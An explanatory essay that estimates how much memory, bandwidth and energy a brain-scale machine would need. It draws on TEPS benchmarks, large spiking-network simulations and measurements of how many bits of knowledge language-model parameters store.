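Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures communication between chips separately from arithmetic, which is useful because communication can slow a large machine. The test program builds a huge random graph, which is a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). It then picks 64 starting points and, from each, visits all the neighbours, then their neighbours, until it has reached every point it can. The score depends on how many edges the computer traverses each second. The work involves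 almost no arithmetic, but the next piece of data can be anywhere in the machine.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by treating neurons as vertices and synapses as edges. Each pulse that reaches a synapse counts as one traversal, so TEPS equals the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 pulses a second, the result is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Most of that range comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20.

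AI Impacts chose this measure partly because communication is easier to estimate than computation. Neurons communicate over long distances mainly by pulses, which researchers can count, whereas nobody knows how many useful operations a neuron performs. The group also roughly estimates that the brain spends at least a tenth of its energy on communication, which suggests that communication limits the brain too.

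In November 2014 the fastest computer, Sequoia in California, reached 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's range. NVIDIA reported that a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 GPUs in Dallas took first place in November 2025 with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, 23 times the low end of the range and about two-thirds of the high end. At the highest assumed firing rate, twice a second, a brain with 10^14 synapses would reach 2 × 10^14 TEPS, about half the cluster's speed, while one with 10^15 synapses would be about five times as fast as the cluster.

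However, the graph in the winning run had 2.2 trillion vertices but only 35 trillion edges, about a third of the reference count of synapses. The graph in Fugaku's best entry was closer to that count. Graph500 lists it at scale 43, which means 2^43 vertices, and the standard test has 16 edges per vertex, so the graph had about 1.4 × 10^14 edges. At 2 × 10^14 TEPS, Fugaku could search all of it in about 0.7 seconds.

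The brain's graph also has more connections per vertex. AI Impacts calculates that each neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 in total, incoming and outgoing, while each vertex in the test has 32 on average. The group thinks this difference matters little because search time depends mostly on the total number of edges. Many of the brain's connections are also short, which should make its graph easier for a computer to process than a random one.

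A more serious difference is that an edge in the test has no strength. A program that imitates a synapse has to fetch the synapse's strength, apply it to the incoming pulse and add the result to the receiving cell's total. The fastest search programs also skip edges that lead to vertices they have already visited, but the score still counts those edges. A brain model can't skip a synapse just because another pulse reached the same neuron first. TEPS therefore shows that present networks can carry about the right volume of traffic, but it poorly predicts how fast a brain-sized model would run.

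AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, assuming a price of $0.26 an hour for each billion TEPS. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, which is an assumption rather than a quoted price, the Dallas cluster costs about $16,000 an hour, or $0.04 for each billion TEPS. At that rate, matching the brain would cost roughly $700 to $26,000 an hour.

### How much does a mind need to read?

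All of these calculations assume that a machine would need as much capacity as the brain's synapses appear to have. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that a machine could manage with far less. He considered what hardware could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could do original science as well as John von Neumann. He gave a 75% probability that one gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough, provided that people had worked out the right program and spent some years improving it.

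Byrnes based his estimate of the brain's memory on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that the parameters would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the model held about 100 times as much vocabulary, celebrity gossip, facts about insects and similar knowledge as any one person. That implies a person has about one gigabyte of such knowledge. He assumed this knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex and multiplied by ten to cover the rest, which gave at most about 10 gigabytes for the whole brain. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seemed to him, if anything, too much.

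That rate is 50 times Landauer's two bits a second, and the total is 80 times Landauer's, so Byrnes's estimate is generous compared with those from memory experiments. But it is small for the number of synapses in the brain, since 10 gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit each. He suggested that the brain needs so many synapses because they calculate as well as store. A fact that has to take part in 1,000 separate calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the visual cortex, his clearest example, each small patch handles one part of the visual field and has to learn separately to recognise an edge, whereas a program can use one set of parameters for the whole picture. But the visual cortex makes up only 18% of the human cortex, and he admitted that he had no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

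The graphics card in Byrnes's example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, reads about one terabyte a second from its memory. It could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which he thought was very probably enough for thinking at human speed. He also doubted that a mind has to read everything it knows for each thought. Someone may look at a painting and fail to connect it with a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions the drawing. A brain that compared the painting with every memory would have made the connection without the reminder. Most of what a person knows seems to go unused until something related brings it to mind.

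In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek's memorised books, but left his 75% figure unchanged. At one terabyte a second, the card could read 100 gigabytes only 10 times a second, and it has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Five cards could hold everything and, by reading their shares at the same time, read it all 50 times a second. Since 100 gigabytes is an upper limit, the true amount may still fit on one card, but the limit no longer guarantees that.

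Newer hardware makes this problem less important. A single accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold the full 100 gigabytes and read it 74 times a second. If Byrnes's estimate of stored content is right, a weaker version of his hardware claim holds, with one expensive data-centre chip in place of a gaming card.

One reader thought the estimate was circular because it assumes that a language model from 2022 already contained everything needed for human ability in language. Finding out how much that ability requires is the hardest part of the problem. The division by 100 has a similar weakness. GPT-3 stored more facts than any person, but nobody had measured how much it lacked of what people know about using those facts.

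### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post. He agreed that the brain's true information content is probably far below 10^14 bytes, but thought this had little to do with the size of the circuit needed to use it. He argued that a fast, energy-efficient circuit is never the most compact one. Similarly, a multiplication table takes up more paper than the rule for multiplying, but looking up an answer takes less work than calculating it.

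Cannell illustrates the trade-off between memory and speed with a computer model of a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A program that stores the points in a tree or lookup table needs much more memory but finds each one in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain uses the larger, faster kind of circuit and language models use the smaller one.

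He then estimated the bandwidth. Synapses receive about 10^14 pulses each second, and if each pulse requires reading one byte, the machine has to read 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12, so 100 cards would provide enough bandwidth. But those cards would hold only 2.4 terabytes in total, or about a fifth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses. Storing one byte per synapse would take 4,167 cards. Elsewhere, Cannell estimated that about 1,000 GPUs would be needed because of memory, which is consistent with GPUs that hold around 100 gigabytes each.

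Fourteen TPU v7 chips can read 10^14 bytes a second, but holding 10^14 bytes takes 521 chips, so capacity is now the tighter limit on Cannell's own assumptions. It is also the tighter limit in another commenter's figures. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 steps a second, and found that 17 H100s could in theory do the arithmetic. But the connections would fill 68 terabytes, which would take 850 H100s to hold.

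Bandwidth becomes the limit again if the program can't skip synapses that no pulse has reached. GPUs work best when they multiply complete blocks of numbers, including zeros, and Cannell estimated that a GPU would therefore need 10^17 operations a second to do what the brain does with 10^14 pulses. Even without his allowance for missing connections, reading all 100 terabytes 100 times a second takes 1,357 of the newer chips instead of 521. This costs more, but it is still less than a sixth of one TPU v7 pod.

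Byrnes disputed the trade-off itself by comparing GPT-3 with the language areas of the brain. If compactness requires more computation, as Cannell's principle holds, the compact GPT-3 should need more arithmetic than the brain for the same work. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10^11 operations to process a word and adjust its parameters, which he treated as roughly one thought. If the whole cortex performs 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of it would perform 3 × 10^12 in the 0.3 seconds he allowed for a thought. On these estimates, GPT-3 needs a tenth as many operations as the brain, contrary to the principle.

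Cannell put GPT-3's figure closer to 8 × 10^11 and the brain's between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12, and concluded that the two are about equal. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the question, because they depend on how much of the cortex deals with language, how long a thought lasts, and whether processing a word is comparable to having a thought. Cannell's principle holds for lookup tables and three-dimensional scenes, but examples cannot prove that the brain loses a factor of 1,000 or more because of it.

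Some large language models now use a design called a mixture of experts, in which the network contains many blocks of parameters but uses only some of them for each word. Such a network has the capacity of a large model and does about as much arithmetic as a small one, although the savings in practice are smaller than the parameter counts suggest. This supports Byrnes's view that most stored knowledge can stay idle at any moment. But the design doesn't reduce the amount of fast memory needed, because any of the idle blocks may be needed for the next word.

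Byrnes later came to think that he had confused stored content with capacity. He now suspects that a brain keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Storing these would take far more space than storing only the beliefs a person acts on. This would also explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If so, 100 gigabytes might be enough to run a mind that has finished learning, but one that is still learning might need many times more.

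### The energy cost of moving data

Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. In chips made around 2008, adding two 8-bit numbers takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1. Fetching a number from DRAM on another chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. HBM uses about a quarter as much energy per access as ordinary DRAM modules, which is still hundreds of times as much as the multiplication.

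Most of the difference comes from distance, because sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Cannell optimistically estimates that a graphics card uses about 10 picojoules to move one byte about a centimetre. At 10^14 bytes a second, that is one kilowatt, fifty times what the whole brain uses, not counting the energy for arithmetic. If each DRAM fetch described above brings eight bytes, moving data from DRAM at the same rate would take about 16 to 32 kilowatts.

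Byrnes doubted that this matters much. A machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than his local minimum wage. He is right about a machine of that size, but if each of the 521 accelerators in the 100-terabyte example draws one kilowatt, the electricity costs $52 an hour. A research project could afford that, but the machine would be an expensive replacement for most workers unless it did the work of several people.

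The brain avoids most of this overhead because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it. When a pulse arrives, the synapse passes on a stronger or weaker signal depending on that strength, which never has to be fetched from elsewhere. With 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, one pulse reaches about 1,000 synapses. An ordinary computer would have to bring 1,000 synapse strengths to its processor to do the same work. The brain therefore has no separate limit on memory bandwidth, but it is limited by the wiring that carries pulses and the energy they use.

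Engineers have copied this arrangement in experimental chips by putting the arithmetic inside the memory. But each parameter then needs its own circuitry, which sits idle whenever that parameter is not in use. A conventional accelerator uses one set of fast arithmetic units for billions of parameters in turn, so each unit does much more work.

### One read for many users

AI companies can get around the memory bandwidth limit more cheaply by serving many users at once. When an accelerator runs a model for one user, it does only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it reads. Each second, the TPU v7 can read 3.7 trillion 16-bit numbers and do about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations, or about 620 for each number it reads. Serving one user therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

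If the accelerator processes a word for each of 100 users at once, it reads each parameter once and uses it 100 times. One accelerator can read a model of 100 billion one-byte parameters 74 times a second, which gives a single user about 74 words a second. With 100 users, each gets nearly the same speed, for a total of about 7,400 words a second. The total keeps rising up to about 310 users, when the limit becomes how fast the accelerator can do arithmetic.

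The same arithmetic applies to any large network. Multiplying an N × N table of parameters by one list of N numbers takes about 2N² operations and N² reads, or two operations per read regardless of N. Multiplying it by N such lists takes 2N³ operations but only about 3N² reads and writes. When N is 1,000, the computer does about 667 operations for each value it moves. Accelerators are built for this second kind of work, which language models do when they serve many users at once.

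Sharing would lower the price of a brain-sized model too. If 310 users shared the 521 accelerators, the HBM would cost each user between $7,700 and $14,200, and every user would still benefit from all 38 complete reads a second. This is why a company can offer a very large model cheaply, while a person running the same model alone would have to pay for hardware that is idle most of the time, waiting for data.

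Two things limit the saving. First, each user's conversation needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. This is one of the demands behind the DRAM shortage. Second, users can share one read only if they all use the same parameters, whereas people's brains differ because each has learned from a different life. If every user's copy of a model changed its own parameters as it learned, the accelerator would have to store and read a separate set for each user, and 310 users would need 310 times the memory. Engineers can reduce that by keeping most parameters fixed and giving each user a small set of changes, but a machine that learned as freely as a person would lose much of what makes AI services cheap.

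## Brain-sized simulations: what happens when the network is actually run

In 2012 researchers at IBM ran a simulated network with more than 10^14 synapses. In 2026 a team in China ran one with 10^14 synapses and 86 billion neurons, about the number of neurons in a human brain. These simulations test estimates of the hardware needed, because the program has to hold every connection and deliver every pulse. They take far more memory than the anatomical estimates suggest, and the brain-sized runs with published speeds are more than a thousand times slower than a brain.

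Most of these simulations use a very simple model of a neuron. Each incoming pulse raises or lowers the neuron's voltage, which gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The program advances in small time steps, often a tenth of a millisecond. At each step it updates the voltages, sends any new pulses to the processors that hold the target neurons, and adds the strength of each synapse to its target after the right delay.

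### What a simulated synapse takes up

Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, list what NEST, a widely used simulation program, stores for each synapse. The simplest synapse takes 16 bytes: eight for its strength, three for the delay, one for the synapse type, two for the target neuron and two left empty to suit the processor. A synapse that can learn needs another eight bytes for a running trace of recent pulses. Even the simplest synapse takes 128 bits, 27 times the 4.7 bits reported for a hippocampal synapse.

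Some of this storage is more than the simulation needs. Eight bytes record a strength far more finely than 26 sizes require, and the three bytes for the delay allow for pulses that take 28 minutes to arrive, when the delay in the test network was 1.5 milliseconds. But the program does have to store a target and a delay. In a brain the wiring provides both, since an axon leads to a particular cell and its length helps determine when the pulse gets there. Two bytes are enough for the target, compared with the 34 bits in Dix's estimate, because NEST keeps each synapse with its target neuron and only has to distinguish between the neurons handled there.

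The program also needs an index to find the synapses that a pulse should reach. If a neuron has 10,000 targets scattered at random over 100,000 processor cores, most cores hold none of them and nearly all the rest hold one. Each synapse then needs its own index entry. The previous version of NEST used 48 bytes for a synapse and 136 bytes for its index entry. Kunkel and colleagues reduced the synapse to 16 or 24 bytes and the entry to 24 bytes.

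### Sequoia and the K computer

*10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports that IBM simulated 5.3 × 10^11 neurons and 1.37 × 10^14 synapses on the supercomputer Sequoia. The machine had 1.5 petabytes of memory, which allows at most 11 bytes per synapse. The network ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes.

The synapses were probably so compact because the network consisted of two billion small blocks, each with about 256 neurons and 256 synapses per neuron. Within a block, a synapse's position in a grid shows which neuron it affects, so the program doesn't need to store an address. IBM was testing the design of its TrueNorth chip, and Wong and colleagues say that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the brain.

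The run also suggests roughly how far TEPS overstates simulation speed. If the simulated neurons fired about eight times per simulated second, as they did in a smaller run of the same program, the network delivered about 7 × 10^11 pulses to synapses per second of computing. That is about a thirtieth of the 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS the machine later reached in the graph search.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team ran the NEST simulator on all 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe. The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about a tenth of the reference synapse count. The simulation used about a petabyte of memory, or 96 bytes per synapse, and took 40 minutes to cover one second of activity, 2,400 times slower than real time.

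Kunkel and colleagues' figures account for most of those 96 bytes. The synapses take 21 bytes on average and their index entries 24. About 36 more go to a table that each of the 663,552 parallel threads keeps of every neuron in the network, mainly to record that the neuron has no target on that thread. This table grows with the number of neurons, so for 86 billion neurons each thread would need 28 gigabytes for it, but a K computer processor had only 16 gigabytes for all eight of its threads.

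The same design slowed the run. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) explains that every processor received every pulse in the network and had to check whether it held a target. Each neuron had 6,000 targets, so at least 93% of the processors held none for a given pulse. The K computer could in theory do more than half a million operations for each pulse it delivered to a synapse, so arithmetic was not the bottleneck. Jordan and colleagues changed NEST to send each pulse only to the processors that hold its targets.

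### Cerebellum, mouse cortex and whole brain

Random wiring is the worst case for communication between processors, since any neuron may connect to any other. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, an earlier account of NEST on the K computer, describes a random network of 10^8 neurons and 10^12 synapses. It suggests using the brain's organisation to limit which processors must communicate. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* takes a similar approach to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The program divides the layered tissue into tiles and gives each processor one tile, and the processors exchange only pulses.

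Modelling neurons in more detail changes what limits a simulation's speed. In 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 processors, or only about 62 neurons per processor. Their model calculates each neuron's electrical behaviour in much more detail, and the machine performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 800 million per neuron. Simulating 86 billion neurons in this much detail at the same speed would need nearly 10,000 times as much arithmetic.

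The Digital Brain, a Chinese project, prioritized size instead. In 2024 Lu and colleagues reported a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. According to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, the simulation does not store information about individual synapses. Its synapse count is therefore not evidence that the machine could hold 47.8 trillion separately learned strengths.

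Golosio and colleagues store every synapse. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, which allows at most 25 bytes of GPU memory per synapse. In a separate test, they used 32 GPUs to run a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran about 15 times slower than real time. They identify communication between computers as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

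They also project that JUPITER, a new German supercomputer, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, which they describe as the scale of the human cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that the team had shown such a network running on JUPITER, but the paper contains only the projection. For networks too large to run, the researchers had a few processors each build their share of the network without the rest. This gives a good estimate of the memory needed but cannot show how fast the full network would run. The projected network would also have less than a third of the cortex's synapses if, as the paper says elsewhere, 3.5 × 10^13 is about 10% of them.

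### The 2026 run on LineShine

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. Each node has two processors and 576 gigabytes of memory, including 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory, so it used at most 27 bytes per synapse. The main part of the largest runs took around 50 minutes, but the paper does not state how much brain activity that covered, so readers cannot calculate from it how much slower than real time the simulation ran.

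The machine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of the peak speed of its 18,432 nodes. Pulses cause much of this inefficiency. The average message between parts of the program was only 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages going the same way. They also use the delays in the brain's wiring. If a pulse isn't due for another 75 steps, the network can carry it while the processors work on something else. This approach made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard methods of communication.

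Once a pulse arrives, memory becomes the bottleneck, because the pulse's targets are scattered through memory and the processor does very little work on each before it needs the next. The theoretical bandwidth is more than sufficient. The HBM on 18,432 nodes can read 147 petabytes a second, and delivering one pulse a second to each of 10^14 synapses, at 16 bytes apiece, would require only 1.6 petabytes a second. The program ran faster when it fetched the next synapse in advance, but fetching too far ahead slowed it down, because most of those synapses were not needed. Estimates based on reading memory sequentially, like those for accelerators, are therefore too optimistic for this kind of network.

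The table lists the runs for which memory per synapse can be calculated. For every run except the patch of cortex, the memory figure is the total available or reported, so the program may have used less.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Bytes per synapse | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2012 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 1.37 × 10^14 | 1.5 petabytes | 11 | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 × 10^9 | 1.04 × 10^13 | 1 petabyte | 96 | 2,400 |
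| Square centimetre of cortex | — | 2.7 × 10^10 | 837 gigabytes | 31 | about 30 |
| 1,024 GPUs, 2025 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 2.59 × 10^12 | 66 terabytes | 25 | — |
| LineShine, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | 2.7 petabytes | 27 | not stated |

### Scaling up one measured run

The simulated square centimetre of cortex is the best basis for a projection, because its memory use was measured and includes all overheads. *Scaling of a Large-Scale Simulation of Synchronous Slow-Wave and Asynchronous Awake-Like Activity* reports 837 gigabytes for about 27 billion synapses, or 31 bytes each. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would take 3.1 petabytes and 10^15 would take 31 petabytes. The 3.1 petabytes is 53 times the 59 terabytes that 10^14 synapses would fill at 4.7 bits each.

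LineShine has 13 petabytes of memory, enough for four times the reference count of synapses but less than half of the high count. A model of a real human brain would need slightly more than 31 bytes per synapse, because this program's four-byte labels can distinguish only two billion neurons, fewer than the brain has.

Speed is harder to project because the work is unlikely to divide perfectly across cores, as the K computer's results show. The square-centimetre simulation ran about 30 times slower than real time on 1,024 cores. Even with perfect division, 10^14 synapses would need about 114 million such cores to run in real time, eight times as many as LineShine has.

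### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers such as TrueNorth try to avoid these delays by keeping synapses close to the processors or circuits that use them, as the brain does. Another, SpiNNaker 2, is a system with 10 million cores for brain simulation and machine learning, according to its designers. Other groups use analog circuits whose voltages imitate those of neurons.

*Constructive community race* (2025) describes how a model of a piece of cortex, with its natural density of neurons and synapses, has become a benchmark for such machines. Kunkel and colleagues put a local volume of cortex at up to 10^5 neurons and 10^9 synapses, a hundred-thousandth of the reference synapse count. The published plans are far bigger. DeepSouth, due to start in April 2024, was to perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, enough to deliver 2.3 pulses a second to each of 10^14 synapses.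 A machine could reach that planned speed while running a much smaller network.

### What the simulated networks could do

None of these networks reproduced human behaviour. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from the part of the cortex that handles touch, and compare a normal pattern with one meant to resemble epilepsy. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scans. Better wiring data might help, but research on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests it won't be enough. Biologists mapped the worm's touch circuit in 1985, but researchers still can't fully explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

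The wiring in the large runs was mostly generated statistically. The K computer's network was random. Feng and colleagues used scans to estimate how strongly 19,968 small regions connect to one another, then drew the individual synapses at random. Synapses drawn this way don't have to be stored. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, so the program can recreate a neuron's synapses whenever that neuron fires. In a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions, recreating synapses and using a more compact index together reduced memory use by 78%.

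But a network that a program can recreate in this way contains very little information. A full table of connections between the 19,968 regions has about 4 × 10^8 entries, or one for every 250,000 synapses. If each synapse had changed through experience, the program would have to store them all and could no longer save memory by recreating them.

Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't know enough to set its rules across a whole brain. The K computer's network did include learning, with 64% of its synapses growing stronger or weaker depending on the timing of pulses. However, the network had no task to learn, and it ran for one simulated second, which was too short to learn one. Slowness is a serious obstacle to learning, because at Sequoia's speed one day of experience would take more than four years to simulate, and an 18-year upbringing would take 28,000 years.

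According to Tangermann, Thomas Nowotny, a physicist who works on such simulations, told New Scientist that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, is more hopeful and says that large networks do qualitatively different things from small ones. Both can be right, because a cortical neuron receives about half its input from outside its own neighbourhood, and researchers who model only one patch have to make up that input. A larger model removes that problem, but researchers still lack the necessary knowledge of the wiring.

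A machine may also not need to copy synapses to match what they achieve. Much of the memory in these simulations records where connections lead and when pulses arrive. In an ordinary artificial network, a parameter's position in a table shows which units it connects, and there is usually no delay to record. At one byte each, 10^14 parameters take 100 terabytes, one thirty-first of the memory the simulated version takes, and a processor can read them in order. The slowness of brain simulations is therefore weak evidence against artificial networks that learn by other means. It would be stronger evidence if the brain's learning depended on details those networks leave out, such as the exact timing of pulses, but the simulations so far have not tested that.

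## Trained AI models: how much knowledge their parameters hold

The memory an artificial network's parameters occupy does not show how much the network has learned, so two teams measured this by training language models on artificial data whose information content they could calculate exactly. One team found that the models held about 2 bits per parameter, and the other found about 3.6. At either rate, the largest models could hold thousands of times as much information as Landauer estimated a person remembers, but only a few hundredths of what 10^14 synapses would hold at 4.7 bits each.

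### Facts about invented people

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model has learned, because nobody knows how much non-redundant information the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore generated biographies of millions of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists. Choosing one of 300 universities, for example, carries log2(300), or about 8.2 bits. All the choices for one person carry 47.6 bits.

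The measurement uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose the model, given a person's name, assigns the right university a probability of one half. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits learned for all the facts and for the names themselves, then divided the total by the number of parameters. They left out stock phrases such as "completed her education", which a model can predict without knowing anything about the person.

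Researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on sets of 10,000 to 10 million biographies. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. The number and width of the network's layers made little difference. When a set of biographies required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly.

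Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use what they had stored. They trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorised, with a noticeable loss only in models filled to capacity. This depended on varied wording in the training biographies. The same researchers had found earlier that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them.

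### Repetition, precision and idle parameters

The table shows how the result changes with the model's training and design. The figures for mixtures of experts and junk text were calculated by applying the reported losses to the 2 bits and 1 bit, respectively, measured without them.

| Training and design | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, parameters rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
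| The same, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text junk | 0.05 |

The models used 16-bit numbers in training. Rounding them to 8 bits afterwards lost almost no knowledge, so the models were using about 2 of the 8 bits to store facts. Rounding to 4 bits lost more than half of the stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that engineers could avoid some of this loss by allowing for the lower precision during training.

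The result for mixtures of experts matters because most of the largest open models use that design. The model tested used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity was lower than an ordinary model's by a factor of 1.3. It would have been lower by a factor of about 11 if only those parameters counted. The parameters that are idle for one token evidently hold facts used for others.

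Junk text had the largest effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After seeing the useful material 100 times, the model had learned only a twentieth as much of it as it did without junk. After 1,000 times, it came within a factor of 1.3 of what it had learned from 100 exposures without junk. Starting every useful text with the same marker cut the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. In practice, the web address of a reliable site might serve as such a marker. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm.

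A lot of the material in web text appears only once or twice, so a commercial model probably stores fewer than 2 bits of useful fact per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes). They believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though they did not measure it. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words, so 14 billion bits would allow less than 0.7 bits per word. Storing the exact wording would take several times as much, at about one bit per character, so their comparison can only be about the facts.

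### Random sequences

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on text with no facts or grammar. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. Since no rule connects one token to the next, a model can predict the tokens better than chance only by memorising them.

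The team trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of sequences. The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the amount memorised levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because training may not find the best settings.

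Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average content per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The difference between the two results is more likely due to the training material than to rounding parameters to fewer bits. Morris and colleagues attribute Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits to an estimate based on such rounding, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits before any rounding. A model trained on biographies must also learn how English sentences work, which uses parameters but doesn't count towards the total. It has to produce a person's university in any of 50 phrasings and at any point in the biography, while a random sequence always appears in the same order.

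The models also differed in how often they saw each item during training. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion sequences, counting repeats. Each sequence in a set of 36,000 would have appeared about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for the biographies. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. The 2-bit figure seems better for a comparison with human knowledge because it measures facts that a model can use to answer questions.

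The agreement with Gardner's limit of 2 bits per connection is probably a coincidence. Her limit applies to a single unit, and the random-sequence models, which have many layers of units, exceeded it.

A model trained on real text can learn patterns that help it predict new text, as well as memorise passages. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new ones. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. Once the training set was large enough, the models correctly completed passages from it about as often as new ones, so a correct completion was no longer evidence of memorisation.

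### The largest open models

Companies that let anyone download a model's parameters usually publish how many there are. *Kimi K2*, a 2025 report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its successor has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion, according to Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company released K3's parameters on 27 July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article written shortly before the release, said K3 would become the largest known open model, ahead of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

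Other companies are working at a similar scale. Mistral released a model with about 1 trillion parameters in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that MiniMax planned a model with 2.7 trillion.

Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Fifteen accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and an Nvidia NVL72 rack has seven times as much high-bandwidth memory as the model needs. Current hardware could therefore hold much larger models than companies have released.

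### Inferring the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to infer them from how many obscure facts the models can recall. A model may be able to work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can reliably give the opening date of a little-known museum only if it has stored that date, and storing more dates takes more parameters.

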